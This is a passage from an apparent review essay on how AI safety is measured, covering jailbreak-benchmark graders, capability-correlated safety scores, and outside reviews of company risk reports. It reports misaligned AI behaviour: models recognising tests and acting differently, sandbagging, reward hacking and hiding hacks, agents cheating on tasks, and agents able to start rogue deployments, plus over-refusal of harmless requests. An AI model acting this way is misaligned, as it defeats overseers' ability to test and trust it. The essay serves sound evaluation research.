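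These accuracies apply only to difficult cases. Another LLM judge had screened all the replies, and people labelled only those it called harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge should recognise. If 9,000 of 10,000 replies are plain refusals, and a judge grades all of those correctly and 55% of the rest, its accuracy on all 10,000 is 95.5%. Earlier reports of high agreement between judges and people can therefore be correct even if judges do little better than chance on the replies in this study.

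Human labellers rated 1,437 of the 6,642 replies as harmful, which is 22%. The paper prints 78% next to that count and 22% next to the 5,205 harmless replies, so it appears to have swapped the percentages. Its description of the ratings supports the counts, since replies become rarer as the rating rises. The screening judge had flagged all 6,642 replies, so its precision on the sample was 22%, not 78%. The labellers counted a reply as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice, so a stricter definition would have lowered the precision further.

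*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. That attack used up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many chances to flag a harmless reply as harmful.

This correction removes false flags but doesn't add back the harm that the judge missed, which would also require dividing by the judge's recall. The study can't estimate recall because nobody labelled the replies that the screening judge passed as safe. Labelling a random sample of them would have given at least an upper limit on the missed harm.

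Missed harm can be a larger problem than false positives. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their grader against human labels on 600 replies. Its false positive rate was 2.3%, but it missed 23.6% of the harmful cases.

The correction can also be too large when a request has several flagged replies, because the attack worked if even one of them is real. If each flag has an independent 22% chance of being real, the chance that at least one of ten is real is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or 92%. The study recommends collecting several flagged replies per request for this reason. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because the judges repeatedly misread replies to some requests.

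The study also selected 41 of the 100 requests as easier to grade, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. It chose them with the same labels it used to measure the improvement, so accuracy on new replies would probably be lower. Leaving out the other requests also narrows the benchmark. If propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence, for instance, a benchmark of easily graded requests will contain less of it.

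### Scoring replies by keyword

Keyword matching takes less compute than an LLM judge. A typical rule counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with two other graders on eight kinds of attack against three small open models. The keyword rule counted one kind of attack as successful in 96.0% of 150 cases, which ranked it first, while an LLM judge gave it a success rate of 2.7%, which ranked it last. The researchers read 50 replies from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request.

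They also sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any attack. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, and the LLM judge found at least one for half of them. One author read the responses informally and put the share of requests with at least one success at about 42%.

Nguyen and colleagues had not validated their LLM judge, so its figures of 2.7% and 50% may also be wrong. Their third grader, a trained classifier, gave 62.7% for the attack that the judge put at 2.7%, but 0% for another that the judge put at 37.3%. The classifier is therefore not consistently stricter or more lenient than the judge. Only labels for individual replies could show which grader was right in each case.

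A rule that counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success tends to make models look dangerous, but keyword matching can also make them look safe. In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) found this second effect when they audited their own earlier tests of defences for models that read both images and text. One defence told the model to consider first whether the request was harmful, illegal or unethical. Models often repeated these words in their replies, and the scoring program treated "harmful" and "unethical" as signs of refusal. If a model said that a question was not harmful and then answered it, the program recorded a refusal.

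The program flagged 7,532 of 28,000 replies to harmless questions as refusals. An LLM judge's labels implied only about 138. That estimate is rough, because when the judge labelled 580 of the replies twice, it was inconsistent about which were refusals. But the judge would have had to miss nearly all the real refusals to account for the gap.

The same mistake makes a defended model look safer on harmful requests. When the researchers combined this defence with another safety instruction, the safety score rose in 27 of 32 pairings of model and dataset. They can't tell how much of the rise was real, because they kept only the totals for these runs, not the replies.

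Nutfullin and colleagues also compared the keyword rule with an LLM judge on 246 replies to attacks. The rule flagged 72 as harmful, and the judge agreed on 30 of them, so the rule's precision was 41.7%. The judge found 13 harmful replies that the rule missed, so its recall was 69.8%. These figures do not estimate the rule's usual error rates, because the researchers did not choose the replies at random and used a model rather than people as the reference.

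### Small changes to a judge's instructions

LLM judges avoid some of these mistakes, but their verdicts depend on how the evaluator words the instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade six models on HarmBench's 400 requests using 12 versions of the grading instructions. The measured rate of harmful replies changed by up to 24.2 percentage points between versions, and by up to 20.1 points when only the surface wording differed.

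The order of the models changed much less. Zhang calls the rankings moderately unstable, but their average Kendall's tau was 0.89, which means that fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models swapped places on average. A claim that one model is safer than another may therefore still hold after a change of wording that would overturn a claim that a model gives harmful replies in less than 10% of cases. Both kinds of claim still need human labels to support them.

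### Safety scores and general ability

Even with perfect grading, a safety score may mostly reflect how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, brought this question to wide attention. Their title is a name for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks allow this, they:

1. collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, and rescaled them so that each benchmark had the same average and spread;
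2. found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, which accounted for 71% of the variance, and used it as each model's capability score;
3. ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

Researchers had used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two tests of how well a model's replies match human preferences, to measure alignment. Scores on MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability, and scores on Chatbot Arena had a correlation of 0.62. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench behaved much like another capability benchmark.

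A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability, since more capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But a developer whose score rose because it trained a larger model has not shown that its safety work succeeded. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have one. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation for new safety benchmarks so that readers can take it into account.

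More recently, Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks and found that more capable models tended to do worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. They also examined DecodingTrust-Fair, in which a model uses details such as age, education, race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and gets a lower score if its predictions differ between groups. A model whose predictions better reflect real inequality may therefore score worse without being more prejudiced. Recent commercial releases often include only one bias result, from BBQ-accuracy, the test that ranks models similarly to reasoning tests.

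Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models similarly if both used an LLM judge. Once they accounted for this, measuring the same concept, such as refusal or reasoning, no longer predicted similar rankings. LLM judges may make the same mistakes on different benchmarks, or the benchmarks may all reward good free-form writing. The correlations don't show which explanation is right, but either would make two "safety" scores agree for reasons unrelated to safety.

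### Four benchmarks for agents

A developer choosing a model for an agent might look at a single safety score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one safety benchmark could stand in for another by running four benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each one is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

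R-Judge's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share of records that are unsafe. If that share is π, the program scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69 without reading the records, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the harmless records but scored only 0.70, because it missed many unsafe ones. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on harmless records and its accuracy on unsafe ones. It gives the program 0.50 and o3-mini 0.76.

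Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and each benchmark ranked them differently. Four of them show how much the results can differ (1 is the safest score in each column):

| Model | R-Judge: harmless records cleared | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
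| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst at clearing harmless records. Part of its AgentHarm score may come from limited ability, since the benchmark measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes. A model that tries to do harm and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. But limited ability doesn't guarantee a good score. Mistral Nemo did even worse than Llama on a test of scientific knowledge and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

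With rankings this different, a developer worried about hidden instructions shouldn't choose a model by its AgentHarm score, even if both benchmarks are valid.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the safety scores predicted other behaviour once they had controlled for capability. They measured capability with two knowledge tests, removed the part of each safety ranking that capability predicted, and correlated what was left. AgentHarm correlated at +0.72 with a separate test of how well models resist jailbreaks. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result is good evidence that AgentHarm measures compliance but weak evidence that it measures safety in general. AgentHarm's correlation with a test of whether models blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios was only +0.13.

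The +0.72 is also imprecise because it is based on 19 models, and its 95% interval runs from +0.17 to +0.97. Two other models could not complete AgentHarm, and if both had scored 0.90 on it, the interval would have included zero. A small sample gave a misleading result earlier in the same project. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at clearing harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

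### Different behaviours in one score

A single benchmark can also combine behaviours that have little to do with each other. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks from Stanford. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92–94% of the items on average, so there were almost no differences between models to study. Only the fourth, HarmBench, still separated the 81 models.

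Half of HarmBench's requests are direct, a quarter are set within a longer text, and a quarter ask for copyrighted material. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to most of the results and used them to predict the rest. Giving each type of request its own ability reduced the prediction error (log-loss) from 0.322 to 0.258. The improvement should have been small if a single tendency to refuse explained the results.

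Most of the difference came from the copyright requests. A model can reproduce a protected text only if it memorised it in training, so its score on these requests depends on what it memorised as well as its willingness to refuse. Suppose one model reproduces every protected text but refuses everything else, while another refuses all the copyright requests but complies with 100 of the others. Both score about 75%, although the second is far more dangerous. Zhang also found that the wording of the judge's instructions mattered most for copyright requests, where it shifted the measured rate of harmful replies by up to 39.6 points.

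Without the copyright requests, separating the direct requests from those in longer texts still improved the predictions, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. A single refusal score may therefore summarize those two types reasonably well. Two LLM judges graded all the replies, so some of the apparent structure could also come from the judges' errors on particular types of request.

### Validating a comparison without labels

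Human labels are expensive, and for many languages and sectors nobody has collected any. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, propose three tests that a scoring tool should pass before anyone uses it to compare models:

1. It should separate a model that refuses harmful requests from a copy of the same model, altered so that it no longer does.
2. Its scores should depend more on the model under test than on the other models that the tool uses.
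3. Its scores should stay about the same when someone repeats the test.

They applied these tests to their own tool, SimpleAudit, in which one model plays a user, the model under test replies, and a judge rates the conversation. With reliable models in the other two roles, a randomly chosen run of the original model scored higher than a run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time. The model under test accounted for 52% of the variation in scores, compared with 28% for the model playing the user and 25% for the judge. (Each share allows for the other two factors, so they need not add up to 100%.)

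Gautam and colleagues report that a single run of an unaltered model differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while an average of nine runs differed by only 0.9. The second figure is weak evidence of repeatability because those nine runs are also part of the ten-run average. Leaving out one run moves the average by a ninth of that run's deviation, and 8.3 ÷ 9 is about 0.9. Compared with a long-run average, the average of ten independent runs would typically be off by about 8.3 ÷ √10, or 2.6 points. That is precise enough to detect a ten-point difference between two models, but not a difference of two or three points.

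The authors then compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, as a Norwegian public agency might. They ran each of 36 scenarios ten times on four sizes of each family. Borealis had the higher average score at every size, by 0.8 to 14.2 points. But in the scenarios about language, it had more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes. The largest Borealis model still scored only 43.7 out of 100, so scoring higher than Gemma doesn't make it safe enough to use.

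Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that passing the three tests doesn't establish that a tool measures safety in real use. A program that only counted refusals could probably pass all three. Its scores would separate the original model from the altered copy, depend mainly on the model under test, and be stable. But it would also rate a model that refused every question as perfectly safe. The authors suggest trying the tests on deliberately bad scoring tools to see whether any fail.

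The models that play the user and the judge in the tool also need to be chosen carefully. When a much stronger model played the user, the scores of the unaltered models fell so low that the differences between them disappeared. Of the failures that a leading model rated as serious, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or harmless. Using such a weak judge would make every model look safer.

### Why the errors can point either way

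The same grader can make one model look safer than it is and another look more dangerous. By the error formula, a grader with the error rates that Timm and colleagues found would report a harmful rate of 3.8% for a model whose true rate is 2%, but only 39% for one whose true rate is 50%. The errors cancel at a true rate of about 9%.

The direction can also change as models improve. If a benchmark counts failed attempts at harm as safe, a weak model that is willing to do harm gets a good score. A more capable version that refuses just as readily will complete more of the tasks and seem less safe.

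If a grader flags harmless replies as harmful, a company may train its model to refuse more often. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones, so users could lose useful answers with no gain in safety. If the grader misses harmful replies, the company may release a model that needs stronger safeguards. To find out which error is more common, an auditor has to label random samples of both flagged and unflagged replies for each model.

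## Outside reviews of the evidence in companies' safety reports

Companies decide whether a model is safe to use by combining many test results with what they know about the model's training and its use so far, since one benchmark isn't enough. Some publish their reasoning as a safety report. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports since 2025. Its reviews show what an outsider can learn from the evidence and how much that depends on the access the company gives.

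### How a company builds its conclusion

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several kinds of catastrophic risk, including misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument about misalignment has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. Others are that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had.

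Each claim has its own support. The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment (a set of tests for misaligned behaviour). A single benchmark score may therefore be several steps of reasoning away from the final conclusion.

An outside reviewer can find three kinds of problems with the argument in a company's safety report. Unpublished material may show that a factual statement is wrong or incomplete. The reasoning may have gaps even if every fact is right. The tests may also have been unable to detect the problem they were meant to find, in which case a clean result is little evidence that the problem is absent. METR's most serious criticisms have been of this third kind.

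### The 2025 pilot

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of sabotage. They meant harmful actions that a misaligned model takes by itself and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It made three general arguments about Claude Opus 4:

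- It was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to another.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually broad access. METR received the full text of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from the alignment assessment, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training. METR first used such a checklist with OpenAI, for GPT-5.

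The checklist led Anthropic to correct parts of its report. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out and still act on them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A reviewer who had read only the draft would have had no reason to doubt the original answer.

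METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers for misrepresentations by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed to interview only one, who did not substantially disagree with the answers. One interview is weak evidence that the answers were right. METR could not publish the answers, and it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power was used to train Opus 4 than earlier models.

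METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought some of the arguments were overconfident. Its main objection was to the second argument, which concerned complex tasks, whereas hiding a bad motive might be simple. Training might teach a model to act on the motive without reasoning about it in writing. The same objection applied to the alignment assessment, because a model might recognise a test without writing that it had.

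Anthropic and METR also disagreed about reward hacking. Anthropic had penalised the model for the hacks it caught, which could have taught the model either to stop hacking or to hide its hacks better. Anthropic argued that the model had not learned to hide them, because mentions of hacking in its reasoning had declined at the same rate as hacks in its code. Anthropic expected mentions to decline faster in a model that was learning to hide its hacks. METR replied that nobody knows what rates to expect from such a model. I think METR was right, since the argument needs a comparison with a model known to be hiding its hacks.

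METR was also unimpressed by trials in which auditors found misbehaviour that researchers had trained into a model, because that misbehaviour was broad and easy to trigger. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of them before publication, leaving three significant issues and nine minor ones.

### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, dated February 11 and March 3, and published both reviews in full so that readers could see what had changed. METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from several of its unreleased tests, so it did not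 depend entirely on Anthropic's evidence.

METR again agreed with the conclusion, but with more reservations. It considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment's recall, meaning how much of the misbehaviour it detected. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected it had missed more.

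METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but a company can't have it when deciding whether to release a model. It also depends on someone noticing the incidents, and a serious one can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic did not find the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August, although that happened in a test and not in public use.

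### Why a model that recognises a test can spoil it

METR suspected that evaluation awareness had weakened the assessment of Opus 4.6. Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth if a misaligned model may recognise the test and behave better because of it:

odds of misalignment after a pass = odds before × (chance that a misaligned model passes ÷ chance that an aligned one passes)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model passes the test 95% of the time. A misaligned one passes 20% of the time if it does not recognise the test, and 95% of the time if it does.

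| How often a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2.3% |
| Half the time | 57.5% | 6.3% |
| Always | 95% | 10% |

In the last row, the pass provides no information. Running a hundred more tests would not help if the model recognised them all.

Evaluators have several ways to measure whether models recognise tests, none of which is complete. They can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. They can also ask models directly. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably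 better at this. But recognising a test when asked doesn't show that a model would think about it unprompted, or that it would then behave differently.

In its review of the pilot, METR suggested training a model to tell tests from real use and then measuring how well it does. This would give a better estimate of the most a model could detect, including what it might not reveal when asked.

A more direct method is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes a study of how often models respect warnings. Models that often reasoned about how a test would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look worse than it is, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. OpenAI thinks this is partly because of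 what the model believes the test is for. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of skill might ignore a warning in order to finish the task.

OpenAI's post does not give the size of the gap, but it reports that models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, even though its absolute rates were inaccurate. But an alignment result can support a claim of "very low" risk only if its absolute rate is accurate.

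Developers also try to make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. If the task requires tools, another language model simulates their responses, and inconsistencies can reveal that the setting is artificial. The next generation of models may recognise tests that seemed realistic to the previous one, so developers have to keep improving and rechecking their tests.

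The August Risk Report lists unrecognised evaluation awareness among its limitations. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts that its methods for measuring awareness are imperfect and that models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers believe. It also warns that a model could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of release. Evaluation awareness can therefore undermine evidence about what a model is able to do, as well as what it is inclined to do.

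### The August 2026 Risk Report

In its 186-page August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July, Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions.

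The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These judgements are compatible because a catastrophe requires a model that is both misaligned and able to cause one. METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of their alignment training or the safeguards around them. In rough terms:

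risk = chance of serious misalignment × chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe

Suppose the evidence can show only that the chance a model is misaligned is below 20%. If a misaligned model would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is below 0.2%. If a more capable model would have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe when misaligned, the same evidence about alignment shows only that the risk is below 5%. The old argument then no longer supports a rating of "low", even though no test result has become worse.

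Companies therefore have to make the argument from limited capabilities again for every stronger model, and this is getting harder. In 2025 Anthropic could say that Opus 4 often failed at tasks longer than tens of minutes. The first claim of the August report is narrower and covers only what models can do covertly. Anthropic's best tests for automated research have also saturated, as ai.rud.is points out, so a high score no longer shows the limit of a model's abilities. In 2025 METR had asked for tests that could set an upper limit on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. Without such tests, or better evidence of alignment, reviewers will eventually have no good reason to agree that the risk is low.

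The narrow access also makes METR's agreement weaker evidence. A reviewer who reads only the company's report can find weak reasoning but is unlikely to find a factual error like the one about training pressure in 2025.

In May, METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

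### One assessment of four companies

In these reviews, METR responded to an argument the company had written about risks it had chosen. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR chose the question itself. It asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission.

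METR tested internal models, with access to their written reasoning, and examined unpublished evidence about what agents could do, why they might misbehave and whether they would have the opportunity to do so. It wrote each company a private report, and the company could then approve the unpublished evidence for release, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcement. METR states that the companies removed nothing else important to its conclusions, apart from omissions disclosed in the report.

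According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary, the main finding was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. During the same weeks, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. These findings are consistent because a small rogue deployment that the company can stop is far from a catastrophe. But a reader who saw only the Opus 4.6 review could easily have missed how close the agents were to being able to start one.

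The same summary reports that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If an agent passed half of the hard tasks, counting such successes as failures would reduce its score to 42%. But an assessor worried about what an agent might do shouldn't simply discard them, because cheating successfully can itself take skill.

METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for assessing misalignment than reviews of a single model at its public release. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A periodic assessment can cover all of these models, but it is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can decline.

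### What official guidance asks for

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, the code asks for evaluations with internal validity (the result does not come from a faulty method), external validity (the result predicts behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. Signatories must try to draw out a model's full abilities and reduce the risk that it deceives the evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). They must also involve qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find any despite looking early.

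In its draft guidance, which covers only automated benchmarks, NIST asks evaluators to define what they want to measure, choose a benchmark that suits the purpose, record the set-up, estimate the uncertainty and limit their claims to what the results support. Anthropic gave similar advice in November. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company recommended checking LLM judges against human experts and measuring refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones.

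METR essentially criticizes Anthropic's alignment assessment for having unproven external validity, so the EU code addresses the right question. But neither document sets a minimum for how reliably a test must detect misalignment, and nobody yet knows how to show that a test meets such a minimum.

### Independence, secrecy and cost

As in the Hugging Face investigation, METR accepts free use of models from the companies it assesses but no payment. Donations fund its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably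 have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's criticisms in May, October and November are some evidence against a strong bias. Gyges's other complaint, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. A company that can veto reviews can make the published ones look better than the full set, even if every reviewer is honest. For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. Such a disclosure tells readers that something is missing but doesn't let them judge the material itself.

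The amount of material removed from published reviews varies. METR found the removals from the 2025 pilot small and justified. Much more was missing from METR's November 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk had been removed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

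*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the strongest case for publishing more. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. An outside financial auditor can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A reviewer's verdict therefore depends heavily on judgement, which other researchers can't test without the evidence. McCandlish's concern is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a much weaker reason to withhold the results of an alignment test.

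Reviews also take a lot of skilled work. The pilot took about ten weeks from the first official draft to publication, and the study of Anthropic's research took about eleven. METR (2025) said it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work, which include risk assessment. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to that of its own employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own tests, so some of the material will go unread.

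## Tests of the audits themselves

An audit's procedure may be faulty, just as an evaluation's may be, so the audit needs its own audit, which would need auditing too. Readers rely on an audit to catch a benchmark's faults, but a faulty audit can miss them, and readers can't tell this from the reported numbers.

### A self-audit of five safety benchmarks

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded what went wrong in an audit of their own. They ran five safety benchmarks on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with 200 items from each benchmark. They made surface edits to the items, such as new formatting or a paraphrase, and meaningful edits, such as rewriting a toxic sentence as a harmless one. On most tests, the score should respond much more to the meaningful edits, so they calculated

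ratio = average change from meaningful edits ÷ average change from surface edits

The denominator was the larger of the formatting and paraphrase effects, and never less than 0.01. Five kinds of failure affected the results without causing an error message:

- **Edits that had no effect.** One edit changed how the answer options were labelled. The researchers had updated one file that builds prompts, but the scorer used another. On two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, the scored prompt therefore never changed. This shrinks the denominator and inflates the ratio.
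- **Unreadable answers.** The software that extracted Qwen's answers to TruthfulQA could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong. An edit that changed Qwen's phrasing could therefore change its score.
- **Wrong scoring.** Mistral scored 99% on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping, which looked like near-perfect fairness. But the software had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice.
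- **Broken pairing.** The error bars came from resampling original and edited items separately, although each edited item belongs with one original.
- **An unsuitable ratio.** In BBQ, the meaningful edit swaps demographic details, which should not change a fair model's answers. A low ratio could mean that the model is fair or that the benchmark is broken.

The researchers introduced another scoring fault while repairing the first. Their new scorer for ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech, compared the probabilities of two possible answers, but only searched for them among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither answer was among those tokens, so the scorer defaulted to the most common answer. Surface edits then changed the score by zero and meaningful edits by 0.2, giving a ratio of 20, which looked excellent. The researchers noticed the fault only when they inspected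 the raw probabilities. Across the study, repairs changed the verdict on seven of the ten model-benchmark pairs.

*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) reports a similar discovery about a test program for security software. The program recorded a random seed, the number that makes a random process repeatable, but never used it. When the researchers ran the program again, it found three fragile detection rules instead of five.

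### The six-point gate

Li and colleagues propose six conditions that a result should meet before anyone treats it as confirmed:

1. More than 80% of the edits change the prompt that the scorer uses, and the software can read at least 95% of the answers.
2. The unedited score beats a trivial strategy, such as guessing, by at least two standard errors.
3. The larger surface effect is at least 0.02, so that the ratio does not divide by almost nothing.
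4. The error bars keep each edited item with its original.
5. The report states whether meaningful edits should change the score or leave it alone.
6. After every scoring repair, someone inspects the new outputs and adds a test that fails if the bug returns.

None of the ten pairings counted as confirmatory. Three were ineligible because the edits or the ratio did not suit the benchmark, three relied on unvalidated scorers, and two failed a numerical check. The other two passed every check then in use, but Li and colleagues classed them as exploratory. Li and colleagues had not yet implemented the fifth and sixth conditions, so no pairing could have counted as confirmatory. The lack of confirmatory pairings is therefore not evidence about the quality of the five benchmarks.

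The two exploratory results, both on TruthfulQA, may contain another fault. For both models, meaningful edits changed the score by an average of exactly 1.000. Each answer scores 0 or 1, so every edit to every item must have turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Real models are unlikely to behave so uniformly, but a scorer that swapped the right and wrong answers would produce this figure if the models' choices stayed the same. Li and colleagues had removed such a swap from an earlier version of their code, and they do not explain the 1.000.

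A single case study can't show how common these failures are in other audits. But it supports the researchers' main request, that auditors publish a log of every fault they found in their own work, including how much each fault changed the headline number and whether a repair introduced it.

### Planting faults in software

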